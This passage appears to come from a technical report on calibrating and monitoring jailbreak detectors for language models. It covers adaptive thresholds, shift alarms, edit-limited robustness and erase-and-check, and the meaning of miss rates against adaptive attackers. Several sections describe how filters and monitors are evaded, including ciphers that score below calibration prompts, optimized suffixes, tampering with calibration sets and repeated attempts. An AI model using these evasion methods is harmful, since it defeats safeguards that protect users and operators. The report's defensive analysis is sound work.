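| 0.05 | 1.9 points | 103 | 2 |

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments because it kept the working target fairly stable while still letting it adapt. They advise larger steps where conditions change faster, though these make the target more volatile.

That volatility would be hard to tolerate in the running example. At a step size of 0.05, two misses in a row lower the working target to 0.01, and the system then flags every prompt until it has caught three more harmful ones. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, that means flagging roughly 3,000 prompts. Two misses in a row will sometimes happen by chance, even without a distribution shift.

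Another problem with a fixed set of 40 scores is that the rule has no setting between a threshold at the lowest score and flagging everything. Suppose all attackers switch to a cipher that scores below all 40 calibration prompts. The system then catches attacks only while it is flagging everything. Its long-run miss rate still settles at 10%, but only because it flags all traffic about 90% of the time. The team can fill this gap by adding newly labelled prompts to the calibration set. Gibbs and Candès likewise recommend regularly re-estimating the score distribution from recent data.

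### Bursts of misses

The working target rises each time the detector catches a harmful prompt, so after a long run of catches the system can miss many prompts in a row before it corrects itself. Suppose the detector catches 500 harmful prompts in a row. With a step size of 0.01, the working target climbs from 0.10 to 0.60, and the threshold moves up to the 24th-lowest of the 40 scores. If attackers then adopt the cipher, the system misses the next 64 harmful prompts before it starts flagging everything. The miss rate over all 564 is 11.3%, which is well within the guarantee.

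Opoku and Banahene (2026) give the exact relation in *PromptShift-CRC*. Over any stretch of K labelled prompts, the miss rate exceeds the target by the fall in the working target divided by Kγ. Here the working target falls by 0.576 over 64 prompts and Kγ is 0.64, so the miss rate is 90 percentage points above the 10% target, or 100%.

A team that cares mainly about misses can cap the working target at 10%. The upper limit on misses still holds, because the cap can only make the system stricter, and the cipher would get through nine times in a row instead of 64. The team loses the lower limit on misses, which it probably never wanted, and gets more false positives in quiet periods.

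### Most misses leave no label

The discussion so far assumes that the operator learns the outcome for every harmful prompt. This was realistic when Gibbs and Candès predicted stock-market volatility, because the actual volatility is known the next day, but a jailbreak that passes a filter leaves no comparable record. On the stock data, their method kept coverage close to 90% over two-year stretches, even for Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed version failed.

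Feedback from flagged prompts alone is worse than no feedback. If staff review only flagged prompts, every harmful prompt they find is one the system caught, so the error is always 0. Each confirmed attack then raises the working target, and the threshold goes up. The system misses more attacks, but reviewers never see those misses. At a step size of 0.01, 900 confirmed catches would raise the working target from 0.10 to 1, where the system stops flagging anything.

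The threshold can be corrected after deployment to keep the false-positive rate near a target, because staff can check the flagged prompts and nearly all unflagged prompts are benign. With a 1% target, a step size of 0.01 and 100,000 benign prompts, the bound on the rate's deviation from the target is 0.1 percentage points.

Work on partial feedback often assumes that a system can tell when it has made an error. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers systems that receive the true label only when their prediction set contains it. It drops the assumption of earlier methods for this setting that cases are independent draws from one source. In such a system, a missing label means that the prediction set missed the true label. When a filter lets a prompt through and no further feedback arrives, the prompt was probably benign, so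 the lack of feedback does not reveal an error.

### Checking prompts at random

An operator can get an unbiased sample by also checking some unflagged prompts at random. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) reviews methods that correct for the missing labels by dividing each update by the probability of seeing that label.

Suppose staff check every flagged prompt and a random 1% of the rest. Each miss they find in the random sample counts as 100 misses, so at a step size of 0.01, one such miss lowers the working target from 0.10 to −0.80. The system then flags everything until it has caught more than 800 harmful prompts. A step size of 0.0001 brings the drop back to 0.009, but it raises the allowance for excess misses from 11 to more than 1,000, and that limit holds only on average over the random checks.

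Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume even less feedback. For each prompt, their system either gives an answer or asks for the true label, so it never learns whether any answer it gave was right. They have in mind safety monitors that pass some prompts to a human or a stronger model. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that prompt, and the method then favours the thresholds with the best record. Over T prompts it asks for about T^(2/3) labels, and its expected coverage is at least

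β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where β is a setting between 0 and 1 and M is the number of candidate thresholds.

The test used WildGuardMix, a public collection of safety prompts, and a small classifier that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 risk classes. The classifier had been trained only on plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on adversarial rewrites. The method used labels for about 5% of prompts. Adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, gave smaller sets of possible classes at similar coverage, but the difference was surprisingly small.

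The proven guarantee is much weaker than this performance. With 32 candidate thresholds and the 6,404 adversarial prompts, it subtracts 25 percentage points from β, so no setting guarantees more than about 75% coverage. Guaranteeing 90% coverage would take at least 105,000 prompts and about 2,200 labels. Skalse and colleagues assume that the stream of prompts is fixed in advance, so the guarantee does not cover attackers who react to the system's decisions.

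More importantly for a filter, the guarantee applies to all prompts together, as with pooled calibration, so a system that labeled every prompt safe could meet it. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, random checks on 5% of 100,000 prompts would also find only about five harmful ones, which is very little data for controlling the miss rate.

A team could avoid the wait by sending its own harmful prompts through the detector, since it already knows their labels. The long-run guarantee would then hold for the planted prompts. Whether it also applies to real attacks depends on how closely the team imitates them.

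### Labels that arrive late

Staff discover some misses later, for instance when they investigate an abusive account. Wang and Simeone show that if every label arrives at most d rounds late, the delay adds at most about d/T to the bound on the long-run average over T rounds. Labels that arrive up to 50 harmful prompts late therefore add at most about 5 percentage points to the bound over 1,000 harmful prompts.

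Delay also makes the threshold less stable. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that corrections can overshoot, because the system makes several more decisions before an update's effect is visible. Late labels may also be out of date, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that what matters is whether their information is still useful when they arrive. If attackers change methods every few weeks, a label that arrives after a month corrects the threshold for an attack they no longer use.

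Wang and Simeone mainly address a related problem, in which staff can follow only a limited number of open cases. Their method tracks a random selection of cases and gives more weight to the labels it receives. The number of open cases it needs grows only with the logarithm of T/d, which is encouraging for a small review team, but the constants are large. With 1,000 rounds, delays of up to 50 and room for ten open cases, their general bound still allows a deviation of more than 40 percentage points. They tested the method on medical images, question answering, image classification and wireless signals, but not on safety data. The bound also assumes a maximum delay, which doesn't exist for a jailbreak that nobody reports.

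### Conformal risk control under prompt drift

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to other measures of harm, such as a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Opoku and Banahene studied a method, with the same name as their paper, that combines conformal risk control with ideas from this section and the last. The method gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, relies on the most recent prompts when no past prompt is similar, and adjusts its working target after every outcome. A violation occurs when the risk of the model's response turns out to exceed the threshold.

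Adjusting the working target was mostly responsible for keeping violations near the target rate. The adjustment's long-run guarantee holds whatever the weights are. On artificial data with a 10% target, a fixed threshold had violations 67% of the time, while every method that adjusted its working target had a violation rate within two percentage points of 10%. Without the adjustment, the full method's violation rate just after a shift rose from 9.0% to 21.4%.

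A test with real model output gave similar results. GPT-2, an early language model, continued 4,000 prompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation. Opoku and Banahene arranged the prompts in blocks of different toxicity and measured violations over the first 150 prompts after each change of block.

| Method | Violations after a change |
|---|---:|
| Fixed threshold | 14.4% |
| Adaptive, short window of recent prompts | 10.0% |
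| PromptShift-CRC | 9.5% |
| Adaptive, longest window | 9.3% |

The similarity weights therefore offered almost no benefit beyond what a longer window could provide. Even with the adjustment, the violation rate was 12.1% over the first 25 prompts after a change, compared with 9.0% over the next 125. Opoku and Banahene report that the results were more modest than they expected. An existing method called DtACI, which runs many step sizes at once and favours those that have worked best, did as well or better in most of their tests.

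In all these experiments, the risk is known after every decision. A toxicity classifier can provide it immediately for a model's output. An operator could use a second classifier to label prompts in the same way, but the guarantee would then limit the detector's disagreement with that classifier, even where the classifier is wrong.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar attack

Detecting a shift needs fewer labels than correcting for one. Persist-3, the detector Qian and colleagues built, compares a stream of attack prompts with the known attack sources. It measures how far the protected model's internal representation of each prompt lies from the centre of each source, adjusted for the source's spread, and converts each distance into a conformal p-value.

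Persist-3 uses −log p as the evidence against each known source and averages it over a window of ten prompts. It raises an alarm when the lowest of these averages reaches a threshold three steps in a row. It averages before comparing sources so that a single known source has to account for the whole window. As a result, a switch between two known sources can cause a false alarm while the window contains prompts from both.

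The method needs a reasonable number of calibration prompts from each source. With ten per source, as in the example of 40 prompts from four templates, −log p can be at most log 11, or 2.398, which is only just above the alarm threshold of 2.386 used in one set of tests. The alarm could then sound only if every prompt in the window lay further out than all the calibration prompts from every source.

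Qian and colleagues held out each of 11 attack methods in turn, using four language models and streams of 1,000 prompts that switched source halfway. Persist-3 had a detection rate of 0.458, compared with 0.648 for the cumulative method, which uses the whole history. Limiting the cumulative method to ten prompts cut its rate to 0.377, so using a longer history accounts for much of its advantage. An old source stops affecting Persist-3 after 12 new prompts. Neither method raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known source.

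Most of the attacks they missed resembled a known source. Across the 11 attack methods, the correlation between distance from the nearest known source and Persist-3's detection rate was 0.98.

After an alarm, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review. Qian and colleagues replayed streams containing 1,729 attacks that had originally succeeded against a Llama 2 model. One existing guardrail stopped 39.7% of these attacks on its own, 47.1% with Persist-3 and 49.7% with the cumulative method. Another, Prompt Guard 2, stopped 30.4%, 37.4% and 40.0%, respectively. These gains assume that escalation always prevents the harmful answer. Each 100 extra escalations stopped five to eight more attacks.

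The streams contained only attack prompts, so the extra escalations affected no benign users. In live traffic, an operator would first have to use a filter to pick out the attacks, and any the filter missed would never reach the monitor.

### Watching the scores

Leong tested a monitor that needs no labels and can run on all traffic. It compares the distribution of the last 100 or 200 detector scores with a frozen set of reference scores, and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold. Leong set this alarm threshold using 50 streams with no shift.

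The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each stream began with 500 benign prompts, then switched entirely to prompts from a shifted collection, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream with no switch. It eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the other 13.2% had false alarms rather than missed shifts. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Average delays for individual pairings of classifier and shift, across both window sizes, ranged from 23.5 prompts for DeBERTa on public jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on prompts that mixed languages.

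Ordinary variety in benign traffic was a bigger problem. When Leong ran the DeBERTa monitor on a mixture that included creative writing, code and multi-turn chats, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample of that mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator should therefore calibrate the alarm threshold on its own traffic and recalibrate it when its users change.

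Live attacks are also much rarer than in the main experiment. In a simulation where only some prompts came from the shifted source, the monitor detected the change in 80% of runs only when those prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. A cumulative test called CUSUM detected the change at 4%, after about 930 prompts. However, its false-alarm rates in two runs on mixed benign traffic were 100% and 6.6%, and Leong does not claim that it is reliable on such traffic.

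### Alarms and the miss rate

The monitor can fail to raise an alarm even when the miss rate rises sharply. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the scores of all harmful prompts can move the overall score distribution by at most 0.001, but the alarm thresholds in two of Leong's tests were 0.187 and 0.292. Even if the system went from missing 9.8% of harmful prompts to missing all of them, the monitor would have almost no chance of detecting the change.

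More attacks would not necessarily help, because a successful attack gets the same low score as a benign prompt. Leong streamed 22 prompts with suffixes optimized to fool DeBERTa, and DeBERTa's own monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

An alarm can also sound when the miss rate hasn't changed, as it did for the mixed benign traffic. Qian and colleagues note that an alarm does not by itself establish a loss of coverage. Even when the alarm is about a new attack source, the detector may catch the new attacks as easily as the old ones. Opoku and Banahene checked whether errors were more common on unfamiliar prompts. In the GPT-2 test, the tenth of prompts least like earlier ones had a violation rate 4.4 percentage points lower than the rest.

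An alarm is still a good reason to audit the threshold on harmful prompts from the new source, as long as those prompts don't all come from the flagged queue.

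## Can the guarantee cover prompts that an attacker has altered?

Monitoring and recalibration deal with attacks that have already happened. If a team can describe in advance how an attacker might alter a prompt, it can allow for those changes when it sets the threshold. For example, an attacker might add odd text to the end of a harmful request to lower the score of a prompt the detector would otherwise catch. The ordinary guarantee doesn't cover the altered request because the calibration prompts don't contain similar changes.

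In security research, a threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make, such as "append up to 20 words" or "delete up to two words". For each prompt x, it defines a set B(x) of versions that the attacker may send, including x itself. The methods below all need such a limit, so they give no guarantee against attackers who can change prompts without limit.

### Calibrating on the lowest reachable score

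For each of its 40 harmful calibration prompts, the team finds the lowest score that any permitted version gets:

lowest(x) = min s(x′), over all x′ in B(x).

The team then sets the threshold at the 4th-lowest of these 40 values. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) prove in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* that this keeps the guarantee. The team computes the value the same way for every prompt, so the 40 values and the new prompt's value are exchangeable. By the rank argument, the new prompt's value falls below the threshold with probability at most 4/41. Otherwise, every permitted version of the new prompt scores at or above the threshold, so the system flags whichever one the attacker sends.

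The average miss rate is therefore at most 9.8%, even if the attacker knows the detector, the threshold and all 40 calibration prompts. If the original prompts are independent draws, the 18.3% limit at 95% confidence also holds. But the request the attacker starts from must still be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, so the guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of requests, even unaltered ones.

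Covering altered prompts requires a lower threshold, which produces more false positives. The team can measure these on its 400 benign prompts without altering them, since ordinary users aren't trying to lower their prompts' scores.

The team can instead get the same protection at screening time by keeping its ordinary threshold and giving each incoming prompt the highest score of any prompt the attacker could have started from. The true original is one of these, so the system flags the altered version whenever it would have flagged the original. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, point out that the set of possible originals can differ from B(x). For example, if the attacker can add words, the system has to consider prompts with words removed.

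### Why a search is not enough

Finding the true lowest score is often impossible, because there are too many versions to try. A bound used in its place is safe only if it is at or below the true lowest score. Attacking the calibration prompts with a search program and using the lowest scores it finds may not meet this condition, because the search can miss the lowest-scoring version. For example, it might get a prompt down to 0.60 when some permitted version scores 0.20. If searches fall short like this on many prompts, the threshold will be too high, and an attacker with a better search will get through more often than the guarantee allows.

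If the calibration prompts are altered with a search, the 4/41 bound holds against an attacker who runs the same search with the same number of tries, because the altered calibration prompts and the attacker's new prompt are then exchangeable.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested calibration with attacked examples on four image datasets. Their attack takes one step in the direction that most increases the model's error, changing each pixel value by up to a set limit. They calibrated with limits of 8/255 and 16/255, where 255 is the full range of a pixel value, and tested with limits from 2/255 to 22/255. With a 90% target, coverage fell with stronger test attacks and rose with stronger calibration attacks. Coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a band of test strengths.

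Their theory predicts that a stronger calibration attack moves this band without widening it, but they report that it widened in the experiments. The attacker used the same one-step method as the calibration. The results therefore support preparing for a known attack whose strength is somewhat uncertain, but they don't show what happens when an attacker searches harder.

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, offer a weaker guarantee that covers most random changes. Their method applies many random changes to each calibration example and sets a limit that most of them meet. For 90% coverage, the limit could cover about 94.7% of the changes for 95% of the examples, since 0.947 × 0.95 is 0.90. This would suit accidental typing errors better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker would look for changes in the remaining 5.3%.

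### Bounding the lowest score

Researchers have two main ways to get a safe bound without trying every version. One is neural-network verification, which takes the range of values each input number may have and computes a range that must contain the network's output. An exact verifier finds the true lowest score but is slow. Faster verifiers give a range that is too wide, which keeps the guarantee but lowers the threshold further than necessary.

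Verification needs access to the model's weights and becomes harder as the model grows. Jeary and colleagues needed about half a second per image for a small network and 7.2 seconds for a larger one. They say that for large networks, exact methods would take too much computation and fast methods would give bounds too loose to be useful. They tested only small and medium-sized networks, so a guard model with billions of parameters is presumably far too large to verify.

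Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an input many times and combine the model's answers. For a conformal threshold, the system can record the share p of noisy copies that score above some cut-off. Moving an image slightly barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, so this share can't change much. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the attacker can move the image by a distance of at most r, the share for the altered image is at least

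Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a share of 90% can't fall below 78%. This bound holds for any model, however erratic its scores are without noise. But the system has to run the model many times per input, and it only estimates p, so it must allow for sampling error.

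### Results on images

Gendler, Weng and colleagues combined smoothing with conformal prediction in 2022. Their method replaces each score with a smoothed one that can change by at most r/σ, and shifts the threshold by that amount. Their proof assumed exact averages over the noise, which a real system can't compute. Yan, Romano and Weng repaired the guarantee in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) by adding margins for sampling error. These margins reduce precision, so they also introduced techniques to limit the loss.

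In these experiments, the system returns a set of possible labels for each image. Protection adds extra labels to the set, much as it adds false positives for a detector. When Jeary and colleagues tested the repaired method without the extra techniques, it returned every possible label on all three datasets.

The paper's own method, which uses verification, did better. The table shows results with 4,500 calibration images and a 90% target, under attacks that moved an image by a distance of at most 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other datasets.

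| Dataset and number of labels | Coverage, ordinary method | Labels per set | Coverage, lowest-score calibration | Labels per set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 10 labels | 87.8% | 1.7 | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 labels | 89.0% | 6.7 | 98.3% | 23.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 labels | 88.6% | 38.2 | 96.5% | 77.8 |

The attacks lowered the ordinary method's coverage by only one or two points, but protecting against them doubled or tripled the size of the sets. A guarantee has to allow for every change within the limit, including ones that no search has found. Coverage of 96% to 99% against a 90% target also suggests that the bounds were looser than necessary.

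Later smoothing methods are more efficient. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) got tighter bounds by using the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of only the average. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski then replaced each noisy score with a yes or no for whether it passes a cut-off. This let them apply the smoothing formula once for the whole calibration set instead of once per image, and use exact Clopper-Pearson limits for the sampling error. On CIFAR-10, about 150 noisy copies per image were enough to produce small prediction sets.

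*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) uses a single noisy copy. The table compares the average number of labels per set for the three methods on CIFAR-10, with a 90% target and σ = 0.5.

| Largest change allowed, r | Whole distribution, 2,000 copies | Single certificate, 2,000 copies | Single sample, 1 copy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
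| 0.06 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 10.0 |

These changes are many times larger than those Jeary and colleagues allowed, and the sets are mostly smaller. Part of the difference may come from the models, since the smoothing experiments used networks trained on noisy images.

The calibration sets were also closer in size to what a safety team might have. The single-certificate experiments used between 100 and 250 images, and the single-sample experiments used about 205.

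### A stricter target needs more prompts

The single-sample method applies the ordinary conformal rule to noisy inputs, but with a stricter target error rate:

α′ = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).

The difference between α and α′ offsets the coverage an attacker could remove. The smallest workable calibration set has 1/α′ − 1 examples, so it grows quickly as the permitted change gets larger. For a 10% target and σ = 0.5, the minimum sizes are as follows.

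| Largest change allowed, r | Stricter target, α′ | Fewest calibration examples |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 26 |
| 0.50 | 1.1% | 88 |
| 0.75 | 0.27% | 369 |

This explains why the single-sample method returned all ten labels at r = 0.75. It had about 205 calibration images and needed 369. With 40 examples, the largest change it could allow is about 0.34. Calibrating on the lowest reachable scores avoids this problem because the rank stays at 4 out of 40 under any threat model, although the scores get lower.

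The single-sample guarantee is also an average over the random noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can find a change that defeats it, so an operator would have to draw fresh noise for every prompt. An attacker who could resubmit the same prompt would then get a new chance each time. The method is faster, however, taking under three minutes on 5,000 ImageNet images with a large vision model, while a comparable method with 128 copies per image took nearly six hours.

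One of the experiments controls a miss rate directly. The system masks the parts of a street photograph that may contain a given type of object, and misses at most 15% of that object's pixels on average. With 100 calibration images, protecting against changes of up to 0.06 raised the masked share of the picture from 8.3% to 11.0% for cars, which covered 5.4% of the picture, and from 18.9% to 25.2% for pedestrians. These increases are a better guide than set size to how many false positives the protection might add in a detector, but they come from a single run.

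Such guarantees apply only to the type of change they were built for. Qian and Xing report that the 2022 smoothing method fell below its target coverage in a preliminary CIFAR-100 test with pixel changes of 8/255. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.7, more than twice the largest change in the tables above.

### From pixels to words

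An attacker can't add 0.01 to a word. A team could convert prompts to embeddings and smooth those, but it wouldn't know which rewordings a guarantee for small changes to an embedding covers. Replacing one word may change the embedding by more than the guarantee allows.

Limits on the number of edits make more sense for text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites CERT-ED, which certifies text classifiers against a limited edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) also extended smoothing to data of zeros and ones. They tested it on Cora-ML, a network of research papers, each with a list of the words it contains. In the single-certificate experiments on the same network, the attacker could add up to one word and remove up to three. These lists ignore word order. Zargarbashi and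 Bojchevski also warn that the test is unrealistic, because a model could be perfectly robust just by memorising the unaltered network.

For some simple edits, a team can find the exact bound by scoring every altered version of a prompt. Suppose the attacker may delete up to two words. A 50-word prompt has 1,276 such versions, including the original. For its 40 harmful prompts of that length, the team can score all of the roughly 51,000 texts and find the lowest score for each prompt. Screening new prompts then takes no more work than before.

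Suffixes need the screening-time version, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-word suffixes, far too many to try on the calibration prompts. A technique called erase-and-check scores the incoming prompt with the last 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 words removed, and takes the highest of the 21 scores. If an attacker has added up to 20 words to the end of a prompt, one of these 21 versions is the original, so the highest score is at least the original's score. With the threshold still at the 4th-lowest ordinary score, the average miss rate is therefore at most 4/41 for any suffix of up to 20 words, including computer-optimised ones.

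Benign prompts also get the highest of 21 scores, which increases false positives. For example, removing the last two words of "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill a". If each version had a 1% chance of reaching the threshold, the overall false-positive rate would be between 1% and 21%, and near the low end if the 21 scores were nearly always alike. The team can measure the actual rate by running the same check on its 400 benign prompts.

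The number of versions grows quickly as the attacker gets more freedom over where to put the added words. If the words form one block anywhere in a 100-word prompt, the system has to score 1,811 versions. If they can be scattered, it has to score about 7 × 10²⁰.

Paraphrases are even harder to cover, because they can change every word. A team could raise the edit limit enough to allow a complete rewording, but the permitted versions of a 50-word harmful prompt would then include every harmless 50-word prompt. The lowest reachable score would be that of the most harmless text possible, so the system would flag nearly everything. The team needs a limit on changes in meaning, which edit distance doesn't measure.

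### Tampering with the calibration set

An attacker may also be able to alter the calibration prompts, a realistic risk if the team collects them from user reports, flagged traffic or a public dataset that anyone can edit. With 40 harmful prompts, changing a few is enough to move the threshold a long way.

| What the attacker does | Where the threshold ends up | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---:|
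| Nothing | 4th-lowest genuine score | 9.8% |
| Adds four harmless prompts labelled harmful, with scores near zero | near zero | near 0% |
| Removes the four lowest-scoring prompts | 7th-lowest genuine score | 17.1% |
| Replaces those four with blatantly harmful ones | 8th-lowest genuine score | 19.5% |

Planting low-scoring prompts makes the system flag almost everything, so it doesn't help harmful requests get through. An attacker may still want this if the operator is likely to respond by switching the detector off. To increase misses, the attacker would have to remove or replace low-scoring prompts.

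Zargarbashi and colleagues give a guarantee that holds when an attacker has altered or relabelled at most b calibration examples. Their method considers every clean calibration set that could have produced the one the team sees, and uses the most cautious threshold that any of them would give. In general this takes an optimisation program, which they say runs in a few minutes. If the detector gives each prompt one score and an alteration can move that score any distance, the team can find the threshold by counting. At least four of the clean scores were at or below the clean threshold. If the attacker altered at most b of them, at least 4 − b are still there, so the (4 − b)-th lowest score in the tampered set can't be above the clean threshold.

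A team should therefore use the 3rd-lowest score if it suspects one altered prompt, and the lowest if it suspects three. With four altered prompts, no threshold is usable. The theorem doesn't cover prompts that an attacker has added or removed, but the same counting works for up to three removals when 40 prompts remain.

A team that wants 95% confidence in its 10% limit is already using the lowest of its 40 scores, so it cannot tolerate any altered prompts. It would need 46 harmful prompts to tolerate one alteration and 76 to tolerate three.

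On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that one maliciously changed label lowered the ordinary method's coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two lowered it to 85.9%. Their method restored coverage to about 90%, but the average set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 with one changed label and 1.62 with two. The sets were much larger when the attacker could alter every calibration image by a distance of up to 0.25, averaging 7.3 of the ten labels after allowing for sampling error.

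The team can combine this protection with the one against altered prompts by finding the lowest reachable score for each calibration prompt, then using a lower rank to allow for tampering. With three suspected alterations, the threshold would be the lowest of the 40 resulting scores, and the false-positive rate would probably be high.

None of this protects against planted low-scoring prompts, which lower the threshold, because a more cautious threshold is lower still. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their guarantee for attackers who want to reduce coverage, and that others may want to make the prediction sets larger. Only the few lowest-scoring prompts determine the threshold, so someone can read those and remove any that aren't harmful. Missing prompts are harder to notice, so the team should also keep a record of every prompt it collects.

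## What does a stated miss rate mean when the attacker chooses the prompts?

Suppose an operator announces that its detector misses 10% of attacks. Some readers will take this as an average over attackers drawn at random from some fixed population. Others will take it as a limit on every attacker, so that even the most skilled gets at most 10% of attacks through. Still others will think that an attacker who keeps trying has a 10% chance of ever succeeding.

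Ordinary conformal calibration supports a claim only about the average miss rate. Suppose 100 people attack the system, and 90 of them never get past the detector while the other ten always do. The average miss rate is 10%, but it is 100% for the ten people the operator most needs to stop. If instead all 100 have a 10% chance of getting past the detector on each attempt, the average is the same, but most of them will get through within ten attempts.

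Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same confusion in research on jailbreaks. In one well-known comparison, one method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had only one. A method that works on just 1% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. They argue that a success rate means little without a threat model that defines success, the kinds of request and the attackers' resources.

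### A random attacker from a fixed pool

*Conf-Guard* makes a good case that whole conversations can be exchangeable even when attackers adapt. Suppose the operator picks an attacker at random from a finite pool for each conversation, and that person tries as hard as possible to get a harmful answer. The attacker can read every reply and change tactics after a refusal. If the next conversation comes about in the same way as the calibration conversations, it is exchangeable with them, which is all the method needs. The paper suggests that a developer could collect such data by choosing red teams (people it pays to attack its own system) at random.

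The usual bound of 4/41 then holds for later attacks from the pool. It holds however skilled the attackers are, provided the pool already has the same mix of skill as the later attackers.

That proportion is hard to get right. Suppose skilled attackers succeed 80% of the time and everyone else about 6%. The average success rate is then about 10% for a hired pool that is 5% skilled, but about 25% for real attackers if 25% of them are skilled. Persistent attackers cause a similar problem, because the argument gives each attacker the same chance of selection, while in live traffic someone who makes 100 attempts counts 100 times. The operator also has to draw an attacker independently for each conversation. Four red-teamers who write ten conversations each, like the four templates in the earlier example, may provide little more information than four conversations.

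The attackers in the pool must also react to the same threshold before and after calibration. An attacker who knows nothing about the filter behaves the same way with or without it until it halts the conversation, so the guarantee covers that first conversation. The attacker can then use what they learned to try a different approach.

Suppose the team collects its 40 conversations with the filter off and sets the threshold at 0.70. Attackers learn to stay below 0.70. The team collects 40 more conversations, and the 4th-lowest score is now 0.50, so it lowers the threshold to match. But those attackers were reacting to a threshold of 0.70, so the new calibration set doesn't show how they will react to 0.50.

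### Attackers copy what works

Random selection from a pool also assumes that one person's success doesn't affect what the next person sends. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *What Victims Take Away*, using records from the online game Tensor Trust. Players wrote instructions for a language model to guard an account and tried to break into each other's accounts. They could read every attack on their own account. The records cover 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024.

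After an attack broke their defence, players used the same text against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases. They did so in only 0.03% of cases for similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. Near-misses, where the model's reply began with "access granted" but didn't count as a success, were reused about as rarely as outright failures. Of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, 23.2% used text that the attacker had received before first using it.

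The game rewarded attacks and gave victims a copy of each one, so copying was unusually easy. But people also trade jailbreaks on public websites, including the one where Piet and colleagues found users voting on templates.

Attackers can raise the miss rate quickly by copying prompts that the detector missed. Suppose 1,000 people each send one attack and the detector misses 100 of them, or 10%. Other people then send ten copies of each missed prompt. If the team hasn't changed the detector or the threshold, every copy gets the same score as the original, so the detector misses all 1,000 copies. The miss rate over the 2,000 attacks is 55%.

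The extreme case is a single reusable bypass, a piece of text that brings almost any harmful request below the threshold. The detector misses close to 100% of harmful requests from people who have it, and the 10% average applies only to people who don't. Defenders can copy too. After players in Tensor Trust changed a defence that had failed, attacks of the same family became 24.5 percentage points less successful against them, relative to other defenders. But those players could see which attacks had worked, which an operator often can't.

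### Ten tries at a 10% miss rate

Even without copying, a low miss rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a detector has a 10% miss rate and its misses are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of getting at least one prompt past it. After 22 attempts the chance is 90%. A lower miss rate only means that the attacker needs more attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a success rate of 1% per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

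In the running example, the true miss rate depends on the calibration set, and all ten attempts face the same threshold. Averaged over the possible calibration sets, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 60%, which is not much more reassuring.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If the detector is deterministic, a blocked prompt will be blocked again if resent, and different wordings of one request may all get similar scores. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by giving each request its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution. The table applies that idea to four cases, each with a 10% miss rate on the first attempt.

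| How the chance of success varies between requests | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% for every request | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Moderately, Beta(1, 9) | 53% | 92% |
| Widely, Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 26% | 41% |
| One request in ten always succeeds, the rest never do | 10% | 10% |

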